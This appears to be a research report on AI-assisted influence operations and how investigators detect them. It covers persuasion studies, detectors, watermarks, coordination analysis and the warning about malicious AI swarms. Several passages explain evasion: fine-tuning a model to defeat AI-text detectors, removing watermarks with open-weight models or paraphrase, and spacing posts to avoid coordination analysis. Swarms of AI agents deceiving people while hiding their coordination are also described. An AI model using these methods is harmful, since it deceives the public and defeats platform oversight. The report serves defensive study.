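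*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots persuaded about as well as real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they also found that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

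A rough calculation shows that reach can matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose each view of a Fish Food tweet came from a different person. If the least popular tweet, with 57 views, affected people as strongly as GPT-3's articles affected Goldstein's readers, about 11 of them would have changed their answer (57 × 0.191). If the most popular tweet, with 150,000 views, had a hundredth of that effect, it would still have changed about 290 answers (150,000 × 0.00191).

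### What the Internet Research Agency achieved

The Internet Research Agency is the natural comparison. It had far more readers than any of the newer operations, but its effect on them seems to have been small. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's feed, based on the accounts they followed.

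One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts. Most of the exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans and needed little persuading. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

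An earlier study by Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for late 2017. Among 1,239 Twitter users, those who had interacted with the agency's accounts showed no substantial change on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over about a month.

Neither study covers Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also very active, and neither can rule out a small effect. A shift too small for a survey of 1,500 people to detect could still matter in a close election. The results also don't apply to the emails that the GRU stole and published through DCLeaks, which newspapers covered for weeks. But the studies make it hard to argue that the agency's posts changed many minds, so a newer operation could match the agency's effect and still have little influence.

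### Old and new side by side

| | Internet Research Agency | Chinese provincial teams | Bangladeshi operator | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 to 500 | 300, by their own count | 1 | Unknown |
| Cost | About $12 million in 2016 for all of Project Lakhta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Languages | Mainly Russian and English | Chinese, Japanese and English | Bengali | English and Persian |
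| Output | 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts | Over 50,000 posts on Western platforms by one unit | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Almost 100 articles, plus comments |
| Reach | Up to 126 million people on Facebook; 3.3 million page followers | Under 150 posts with more than 300 shares or comments | No known audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos | About a dozen outlets |
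| Effect | No measurable change in attitudes among the Twitter users studied | Dissidents gave up, according to the operators | Not studied | Not studied |

The clearest improvement is in staff, as the Bangladeshi case shows. Languages have become cheaper too.

The Chinese figures are less impressive. Under the quota that Ludmila Savchuk described at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, 300 workers would have produced at least 49,500 posts and comments in a single shift (300 × 165). The Chinese unit may have been smaller than the whole provincial staff, and operators also claimed millions of posts on Chinese networks. Still, its foreign output would not have been unusual for the Agency in 2015.

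The comparison of reach is unfair to the newer operations in one respect, because the Internet Research Agency built its following before the big platforms were looking for it. Facebook and X now remove fake accounts much faster, so the agency's 400 people would probably do worse today, with or without chatbots. Comparing Spamouflage before and after its operators had chatbots is fairer, though this is only one case. It had few readers before, and the Chinese law enforcement campaigns that OpenAI connects to it still have few.

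### The case that AI mainly speeds up old methods

Dark Clark had the highest rating and depended least on generated text. Its operators impersonated officials and hired researchers who did not know whom they worked for, much as Peace Data had hired freelancers in 2020. NPR reported that AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that "these Russian underlings were trying to use AI to create a shortcut". ChatGPT wrote much of the material for Tech and Tariffs, which was rated 1, at the low end of the scale.

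The experiments fit this reading fairly well. The models roughly matched human writers in both tests of propaganda articles. In 2016, human writers with a large audience failed to produce a measurable change. Cheaper text of the same quality should therefore save an operator money and change little else.

Bogus Bylines is the best counterexample. Linvill thinks AI was more than a shortcut there, because it helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. Peace Data had solved the same problem by paying native speakers, so it could be done without AI. But for an Iranian team with no contacts among English-speaking freelancers, AI may have made the work possible, not just cheaper.

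### What the measurements may miss

The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, so it cannot capture the effect of harassment, which only has to reach its target. The Chinese user used ChatGPT to polish reports describing how more than 50 fake accounts attacked a single pro-Taiwan account on X with hostile comments, false complaints and terrorist images sent by direct message. The reports claim that other dissidents lost followers, posted less or stopped posting altogether.

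OpenAI could check some of this. According to the reports, thousands of complaints had led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers. The account was in fact restricted in late November 2025, and a search for Hui's name returned several impostors. Hui was still posting at the time, as were two other targets, and nobody outside X can establish why it restricted the account. OpenAI gave these operations no rating and wrote that the claims "should not be taken lightly". That seems right, although most of the tactics do not require a language model. The clearest use of AI was to make fake screenshots that accompanied some of the complaints.

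Slow effects are just as hard to measure. In 1984, an investigator would have found hardly any response to the *Patriot*'s AIDS letter, but three years later the story was in newspapers in more than 50 countries. The International Burke Institute, a newer operation, might follow the same path. OpenAI found that the institute's posts had few views and that the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but it thought the institute mattered more for what its operators could later do with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* found at least three of the council's own current and former experts on the institute's list, and none of them had heard of the institute. A reputation like that could be useful in a crisis. It could also stay unused, as most front organisations presumably do, but nobody can refute a prediction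 about impact that has no date.

Undetected operations are the most serious gap in the evidence. Officials and fact-checkers in Latin America had publicly responded to some of Dark Clark's stories before anyone linked them to the Russian group. OpenAI made the link because the operators wrote their reports with ChatGPT, which, as Linvill put it, "helped get them caught". A group that did the same work but wrote its reports without ChatGPT might still be unknown. Some operators also move out of a company's sight after it bans them. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen banned users switch to open-source models, mainly in surveillance cases.

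For several months up to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers had language models pose as ordinary people and argue with members of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. The members found out only when the researchers told the moderators. According to a draft that the researchers decided not to publish after protests, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum is an unusually easy place to persuade people, since its members go there to hear objections to their views. But an operator who did the same elsewhere, patiently running a few dozen accounts with an open-weight model, would not appear in any of the ratings.

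Troll farms also had operations that were never detected, so leaving out undetected operations makes the comparison unfair only if chatbots help operators hide better than before. Chatbots may do so, because fluent text removes the language mistakes that used to give operators away. But investigators in 2016 had nothing like the prompts and drafts that OpenAI now reads, and they learned how the Internet Research Agency worked largely from leaks and former employees.

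## Can an operation still be recognised from its text?

Text alone can still expose a careless operation, but probably not a careful one. An operator who has a chatbot reword every post removes the copied sentences and non-native mistakes that gave away earlier campaigns. Software that compares the meaning of posts recovers some of the lost evidence. Detectors of AI writing are of limited help because so many honest people now write with AI too.

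### Copies and near-copies

Strangers seldom write the same sentence by chance, so an investigator who finds it under twenty names has good reason to suspect a single author. Operators can avoid exact copies by changing a word or two. *Near-duplicate matching* catches this by treating each post as a set of words and measuring how much two sets overlap. A common measure, the *Jaccard similarity*, divides the number of words that posts A and B share by the number of different words in the two together:

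J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 if the posts have no words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same ones. Many systems compare short runs of words instead of single words, so that word order matters too.

Suppose an operator asks a chatbot for complaints about data centres and gets these two:

- "Our power bill jumped again because of that new data center."
- "Server farms move in and suddenly families pay more for power."

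The two comments have eleven distinct words each and share only "power", so their similarity is 1/21, or about 0.05. If a botnet had posted the first comment twice, changing only "new" to "huge" in the second copy, the similarity would be 10/12, or about 0.83. Any sensible threshold would flag the botnet's comments but not the chatbot's.

Investigators can compare meanings instead. A language model turns each post into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The two complaints should have similar embeddings, although they share only one word. But a real resident might write, "Since the server farm opened, we're paying way more for electricity." That comment's embedding would also be similar to both of theirs, and nothing in its meaning would show that a different person wrote it.

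In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured both the gain and the false alarms. They collected posts from 195 real Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the campaign posts, which made fictional claims. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

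Matching identical text worked perfectly on copied posts but scored only 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel had its own paraphrase. Matching similar words scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the paraphrases, partly because they still shared the names of invented organisations, and 0.74 to 0.80 without those names. Matching meanings scored 1.00 on every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

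Campaigns were much harder to find when each channel posted one vague message a day. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest version, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the ordinary ones. It flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state media look like a campaign even when nobody coordinates them.

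Some operators that use language models still repeat sentences across articles. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites of the CopyCop network. Almost 10 per cent of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of articles from the mainstream French press. CopyCop's model could have reworded every sentence, so the repetition probably occurred because people paid little attention to the output.

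### Mistakes and style

A chatbot can correct grammatical errors before anyone else sees them. It is hard to say how often such errors exposed operations in the past, because the known cases, such as Secondary Infektion's forged letter, are anecdotes. The errors were never proof by themselves, since millions of honest people also make mistakes in their second or third language.

The remaining mistakes mostly come from steps outside the language model. A poor translation program can leave a word such as "Svetofor" untranslated. A French video caption in the Russian "Stop News" operation had *ces* ("these") where it needed *ses* ("his" or "her"). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's translation had the right word, and suggests that someone transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French checked it.

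Language models also make mistakes that a human writer would not. On 50 of CopyCop's 84 sites, Icard and colleagues found leftovers from the conversation with the model. One article included a complete checklist confirming that the model had followed its instructions, which included leaving out other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. Other articles slipped into English in the middle of a French sentence. The researchers counted 238 such cases, about 9 per cent of the articles. The count is approximate because they used another language model to find the cases and did not check its accuracy against human readers. A leftover instruction is very good evidence, but most articles had none, and an operator can remove them with a simple filter.

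Operators have also learned which writing habits readers associate with chatbots. OpenAI reported that scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes. Several influence operations have since removed them from their text. Removing them carelessly sometimes leaves a garbled sentence, which is a new clue. Removing dashes probably does little to prevent detection by software, which can use many other features of a text.

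Some of those features come from the instructions, whether a person or a model does the writing. About 11 per cent of the sentences in CopyCop's articles contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the mainstream press. An instruction to leave out other media would help explain why there were so few quotations. The articles were also vaguer and more negative, and became more negative towards the end. But Icard and colleagues compared AI-written propaganda with human-written journalism, so they cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the propaganda.

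Style may also help identify the model. Icard and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes text less when a similar model wrote it. The results supported the earlier finding that CopyCop uses Llama 3. But the effect was strongest for a model nobody had suspected, from the French company Mistral, so the method can narrow the list of candidates but can't conclusively identify the model.

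### How detectors of AI writing work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, and many detectors use the same estimates to examine a finished text. Chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) states the rule that higher likelihood points to AI. The open-source detector Binoculars compares the estimates of two models. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram instead learn the difference from large collections of human and AI text.

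Both kinds need enough text. In a twelve-word comment, one unusual name can change the average a great deal. The first kind also requires investigators to guess which model the operator used, because they seldom know.

Long, unedited English text is the easiest to recognise. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts would still have about a 13 per cent chance of making no errors on 200 of them. The two products agree less often on real newspaper articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), they disagreed about 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero labelled it as human.

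### Short, edited and foreign posts

Most influence operations post short comments, which detectors handle badly. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) left out every LinkedIn post under 50 words because the detector would have had too little text to score. The same cutoff would exclude nearly any comment written to look like a passing remark.

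Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to build a detector for such posts. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained their own detectors on the results. They also tested them on posts by real AI-powered Twitter bots, which one of the researchers had helped to collect in 2023 for an earlier study. The scores are AUCs:

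| Detector | Single imitation posts | Single posts by real bots | Whole accounts of real bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, adapted for several languages | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Best new detector on imitation posts | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Best new detector on whole accounts | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The new detectors did very well on text like their training examples and much worse on single posts by real bots. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts made up for most of that loss. With only 20 posts per account, one of the new detectors reached about 0.97. This is the most encouraging result for finding operations from text alone, but Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that it may not last. The bots in the collection had revealed in their own posts that they were AI, and they ran on models from 2023.

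An operator can also make detection harder quite cheaply. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o write tweets on controversial subjects such as abortion and the war in Ukraine. The detector GPTZero correctly classified 94.5 per cent of a mix of these and human tweets. They then trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 real tweets, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent, no better than chance. The extra training removed most of the features that had made the model's tweets recognisable, such as too many emojis and excessive length. It cost between 3 cents and $26, depending on the model.

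Human readers did little better, with 54 per cent accuracy on the retrained model's tweets. Even a detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on that model's output reached only 71.6 per cent. An investigator would rarely have such examples to train on, because an operator has no reason to publish the model.

AI editing is harder to detect than AI writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested several detectors on passages that a person had written and a model had edited. On one test set, the best detector caught 59 per cent of them, and another, Binoculars, caught less than 1 per cent. When the model had made only minor changes, the best detector caught 13 per cent. Operators who write their own arguments and have ChatGPT correct the English, as the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines apparently did, would often escape detection.

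Results in other languages depend heavily on the detector. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Binoculars only for English pages because it detected just 15 per cent of the AI text in a multilingual test. One of the detectors from Trokhymovych and colleagues scored at least 0.93 in sixteen languages but 0.73 in Chinese, which makes it less useful for investigating campaigns against Chinese dissidents.

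Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional human editing of academic papers written by non-native speakers can influence detectors' results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, which humans must have written. False alarms were rare when only a firm "AI" verdict counted, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. An investigator who wants to catch edited text has to count many of those uncertain verdicts.

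### Watermarks

AI companies could make detection easier by marking their models' text. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that software can recognise but readers don't notice. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before the model chooses each word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half, the favoured one. The division changes from word to word, so no particular word looks overused. Someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the favoured words.

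Watermarks also work poorly on single short posts. Human text should contain about 50 per cent favoured words. If 140 words out of 200 are favoured, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the expected number is 100 and the usual variation is about 7 either way. In a 20-word comment, the same proportion is 14 favoured words, and almost 6 per cent of human comments of that length would contain at least that many by chance.

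A more important weakness here is that anyone who runs their own model can usually leave the watermark out. The software that picks each word from the model's estimates usually applies the preference for favoured words. A company controls that software when people use its chatbot, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs their own. Developers could try to train the preference into the model, but an operator could then try to train it out. Icard and colleagues therefore consider watermarks unsuitable for hostile settings. CopyCop runs Llama 3 on its own machines, and the Chinese provincial teams reportedly do the same with DeepSeek and Qwen.

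An operator can also have a second model paraphrase watermarked text, which replaces many of the words the watermark favours. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) cites earlier research in which paraphrasing substantially weakened several detection methods. A watermark would still help detect text that operators paste from a commercial chatbot, though the company that runs the chatbot can already search its own records for matches.

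### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is right about nearly every comment can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags. Suppose a platform has 100,000 comments and 0.5 per cent of them, or 500, belong to an operation. A detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- Correct flags: 500 × 0.95 = 475
- False alarms: 99,500 × 0.01 = 995
- Share of flags that are right: 475 ÷ (475 + 995) = 32 per cent

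Only about a third of the flags are right. Honest comments outnumber the operation's by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest comments, about 83 per cent of its flags would be right.

A detector like this would still be useful for deciding where to look. It cuts 100,000 comments to 1,470, which a team could read. It would be a bad way to decide whose accounts to close, since two out of three people affected would be innocent.

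### Honest users write with AI too

The calculation assumed that a detector flags 1 per cent of honest comments. That rate may be realistic if people wrote all of those comments without AI, but many people now use it to help them write. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40 per cent of long posts on LinkedIn in 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate, after correcting for detectors' errors, that 24 per cent of the web pages crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The sites in their least connected group included a dog-walking service and a hair salon.

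These people are not hiding a government's involvement. AI helps some of them write in a language they don't know well, as Dawkins and colleagues point out. It may also bring them more attention on LinkedIn, where authors got slightly more reactions and comments on posts that involved more AI. Authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India used AI more than those in the United States and Britain, so a platform that treated AI writing as suspicious would probably flag more of their posts.

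Proof that AI wrote a comment is therefore not proof of an operation. Suppose that AI wrote all of the operation's 500 comments and also a fifth of the 99,500 honest ones:

| Detector | Operation's comments flagged | Honest comments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, no honest AI use | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| Same detector, a fifth of honest comments by AI | 475 | 19,701 | 2.4% |
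| Perfect detector, a fifth of honest comments by AI | 500 | 19,900 | 2.5% |

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would help investigators hardly more than an imperfect one, because it would show only that a machine wrote the comments. Investigators want to know who asked for them and whether that person is pretending to be somebody else.

Widespread AI use could also make it harder to find campaigns by matching posts by meaning. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for both the ordinary channels and the campaign. By the measure used to find campaigns, a typical ordinary channel in the simulation looked about 40 times as coordinated as a real one, and matching by meaning did only a little better than guessing. The simulation exaggerates the problem because a single model wrote everything, while real people use several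 models and have their own things to say. But the effect should grow as more people use chatbots to word their posts.

Detectors can also miss an operation because people wrote its text. Dark Clark hired human researchers, and the International Burke Institute copied most of its experts' articles from real scholars. A perfect detector would have labelled those articles as human-written, and an investigator who relied on it would have stopped investigating.

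## Can accounts, websites and AI companies' records still expose an operation?

Yes, accounts, websites and AI companies' records exposed most of the operations that became public in 2026. Rewording a post with a chatbot doesn't change when the platform registered the account or which other accounts shared the same page that morning. AI companies also hold records that nobody had when the Internet Research Agency was active. However, independent researchers have lost much of the platform data they relied on, which has probably hurt them more than chatbots have.

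### Who shares what, and when

*Coordination analysis* looks for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be strangers. It can find paid humans as well as software, because it does not depend on who or what wrote the posts. The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, and has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that strangers would seldom have in common, such as posting the same obscure links or images, and record which accounts did it and when.
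2. Connect each account to the items it shared, giving popular items less weight.
3. Score each pair of accounts by how much their items overlap.
4. Discard all but the strongest links, then examine the clusters of accounts that are still connected.

Suppose an analyst collects a day's links from 100 accounts. Eighty of the accounts shared a popular news story, while only four shared each of six obscure pages. Five of the accounts posted these links:

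| Account | Links |
|---|---|
| A | News story, pages 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | News story, pages 1, 2 and 4 |
| C | Pages 1, 2 and 3 |
| D | News story, page 5 |
| E | News story, page 6 |

A common formula for an item's weight is w = ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. The news story gets ln(1 + 100/80) = 0.81 and each obscure page gets ln(1 + 100/4) = 3.26. To compare two accounts, the analyst adds up the squared weights of the links they have in common, then divides by the square root of the product of each account's own total. A and B have equal totals, so the calculation is short:

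(0.81² + 3.26² + 3.26²) ÷ (0.81² + 3 × 3.26²) = 21.9 ÷ 32.5 = 0.67

| Pair | All links weighted equally | Rare links weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| D and E | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| A or B with D or E | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| C with D or E | 0 | 0 |

Accounts A, B and C form a cluster with the weights and a cutoff of 0.5. Without the weights, D and E would also have reached the cutoff, although the only thing they have in common is a story that most accounts shared.

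The analyst still has to read what A, B and C posted, because the accounts could be run for a government or by members of a residents' group who share links with each other. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting every cluster by hand. Some clusters are hard to explain innocently. Pacheco's team found six Twitter accounts that had swapped seven usernames among themselves, including "ProTrumpMvmt" and "AntiTrumpMvmt", apparently to raise money from both sides.

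A fixed similarity cutoff can mislead, because very active accounts overlap by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much overlap chance would produce by reassigning the shared items at random many times, taking account of how active each account is and how popular each item is. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce at least that much overlap less than 1 per cent of the time for the quieter pair but more than 90 per cent of the time for the busier one, so only the quieter pair was suspicious.

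Coordination analysis was far from perfect even before chatbots. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine older state operations from Twitter's archives. Its best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranked the accounts in one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly but did worse than chance on an Iranian one, with an AUC of 0.34. These scores also leave out about half of the operations' accounts, which had shared too little for the method to assess.

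### Tests on AI-run accounts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who added AI-written campaigns to real Telegram data, also tested two detection methods that ignore wording. Matching shared links worked perfectly when the campaign's posts included its link and was useless otherwise. Matching posting times scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they posted over six hours.

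Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that an operator can avoid both methods without giving anything up. That is nearly true of timing, but many operations' posts would lose much of their purpose without links. Rybar's comments about Germany and Moldova were meant to send readers to an article, and posts for the International Burke Institute promoted its website.

The software can also misidentify people whom a campaign has persuaded as the people running it. In the simulated version of Telegram, it wrongly flagged some ordinary channels that had repeated the campaign's story in their own words. These errors accounted for 11 of the roughly 65 false alarms in each of two runs.

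Tests on real AI-run accounts are rarer. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) studied accounts including 1,140 Twitter bots that had used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. They turned each account's history into two strings of symbols, one for posts, replies, reposts and pauses and the other for content such as links and hashtags, then measured how much each stretch of activity differed from what came before. The ChatGPT bots alternated between posting and replying much as people do, but changed the kind of content they posted more than people did.

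Ariyarathne and colleagues also examined state operations and found that accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. The pattern varied between campaigns, so software trained on one could miss another. In some campaigns the accounts were hard to tell from ordinary ones, perhaps because real people ran them.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for coordination on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7 per cent showed at least one sign of shared control, such as identical posts, matching hours of activity or numbered versions of one name. In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. Agents can evidently be as repetitive as old botnets, but operators on Moltbook had little reason to hide.

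### Botometer and other classifiers

A *bot classifier* examines one account at a time and estimates whether software runs it. The best known is Botometer, which Indiana University has offered to the public since 2014. It combined about a thousand features of an account, including its language, contacts and posting times, into a score from 0 to 1.

Botometer lost access to Twitter's data before chatbots could make it obsolete. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports that the public used it for almost 80,000 checks in January 2023, its busiest month. Twitter then restricted access to its *API*, the channel through which outside software reads a platform's data, and checks fell to zero by early July. The university that runs Botometer revived it in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores, so an account created last month has no score.

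A classifier with access to current data might still work if it relied less on text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used 2,432 older, hand-labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only profiles and history, such as account age, followers and posting rate, had an AUC of 0.977. One that used only text reached 0.830, and combining both raised the score to only 0.981. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more human, the text classifier got worse, but the history classifier was unaffected because it didn't use the text.

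These results probably overstate how well account history would work against a state. Almost half of the human accounts in the data had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1 per cent of the bots, so the classifier was partly separating well-known people from bots. Also, none of the bots was known to use a language model.

Katyal acknowledges that operators can also buy or steal old accounts. The "Focus Lens News" account on X was repurposed, so its age would have looked reassuring, but its sudden change in behaviour, the signal Ariyarathne and colleagues use, might have exposed it.

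### Traces that fluent text does not hide

Investigators do much of their work by checking what platforms, domain registries and search engines show about an account, page or author, without using a classifier.

*Account creation dates* can show that someone set up a group of accounts together. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that operators had taken dissidents' names on the social network Bluesky before the dissidents could use them. OpenAI searched Bluesky for one of these dissidents, Hui Bo, and found five impostor accounts, all created on 5 December 2024. An operator can avoid this pattern by creating accounts gradually or buying old ones, but both require planning.

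An account's earlier posts can also connect campaigns when the operators don't delete them. On 19 November 2025, one X account posted five tweets with the hashtag against Sanae Takaichi. Its only previous activity was in January, when it replied nine times, with insults and accusations of spying, to a tweet by the dissident Li Ying.

*Page administrators' locations* appear on some Facebook pages. "El Horizonte", one of the supposed news outlets that defended Konstantin Rudnev, gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The network had six such pages, all registered on 14 or 15 October 2025, but two showed no locations. The locations listed for pages in "No Bell", the operation aimed at African audiences, included Russia and Ukraine. Such locations can be misleading when managers use a VPN or live abroad.

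Facebook's public page history can show a renamed page's old names. For example, it showed that "Kenya Watchtower" was formerly "Farmtown5". Newspapers and businesses also change their names, so an old name matters most when it has nothing to do with the new one.

*Domain registrations* show when someone first claimed a web address. The Burke Institute, which lists famous experts, has had its address only since February 2025. A new website gives an investigator good reason to ask those experts whether they belong to the institute, though it isn't suspicious by itself, since real institutes also have new websites when they start.

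*Reused images* can link a new operation to an old one. An X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection, because anyone can copy a picture. Image generators are weakening this method, because a search engine cannot find an earlier copy of a newly generated face.

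*Authors with no verifiable past* are still hard to disguise. A missing record proves little about a young freelancer, but someone with a doctorate, as "Dr Manuel Godsin" claimed to have, normally has a record. Operators can avoid the problem by hiring real researchers, as the operators behind "Dark Clark" did.

Accounts, websites and AI companies' records reveal deception more reliably than they identify a government behind it. Investigators usually need several consistent pieces of evidence, and even then they may not learn who paid for the operation.

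### What AI companies' records add

An AI company has the text before anyone posts it. Its investigators can search the public web for the same sentences and find the seemingly unconnected accounts that posted them, as OpenAI did with the tweets from a single Rybar prompt. Unlike AI-writing detection, this method does not rely on guessing whether a machine wrote something, and it works on a twelve-word comment if the wording is distinctive enough.

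Matched posts can also lead investigators to work that operators did without the company's models. OpenAI found the Burke Institute's website and its copied articles by following posts that operators had generated with ChatGPT to promote them.

Operators' own reports describe intentions that an outsider could only infer. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team had ChatGPT edit a report on how to build a lasting presence on Facebook. The report recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, accounts that interact to amplify a message, and ads to reach more people. OpenAI says the team also planned to keep backup accounts and to run different accounts separately to keep the platform from detecting coordination. A platform that knew of this plan could look for the backups before the team used them.

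In the Rudnev network, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions. The instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress updates. They are good evidence of central direction, and stronger evidence than identical posts.

Platforms and AI companies see different parts of an operation, so sharing leads makes it easier to reconstruct the whole. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the "No Bell" operation. Meta had the Facebook pages, while OpenAI had the drafts and the Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account and Meta removed the pages.

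AI companies have no prompts to search or accounts to ban when operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CopyCop does. Investigators then need public traces, a leak or a mistake elsewhere, such as the ChatGPT user's report that mentioned the Chinese teams' local models.

### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that autonomous agents could make coordination much harder to detect. *Science* published the article in January 2026. Filippo Menczer, a co-author, helped develop the method described above for detecting coordination.

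They define a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people and platforms respond, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

Coordination analysis treats similarity between accounts as suspicious when independent people would be unlikely to produce it. Agents could remove that similarity by using different slang and posting at different times. They could also test many variations and pass the successful ones on to the rest of the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, so that a cluster of accounts would look like neighbours angry about the same thing.

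They present these dangers as conditional and recommend public audits, tests against simulated swarms and permanent monitoring by platforms. They do not expect any detector to catch everything, but aim to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely.

Some of a swarm's abilities have appeared in documented operations, but each in a different one. One operation used a model to keep its personas consistent, another had an agent hold live conversations, and a third automated the production of fake news. Investigators did not report agents that planned a campaign together and changed tactics on their own in any of these cases. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) likewise concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

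A simulation suggests that autonomous agents might coordinate visibly enough to expose an operation. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, placed ten campaign agents among 40 ordinary ones and instructed the ten to promote a candidate and a hashtag. One version gave the campaign agents only their goal, another also identified their teammates, and a third had them regularly discuss strategy and vote on it. Identifying teammates produced almost as much coordination as voting. The agents reshared the same posts, interacted closely and told increasingly similar stories.

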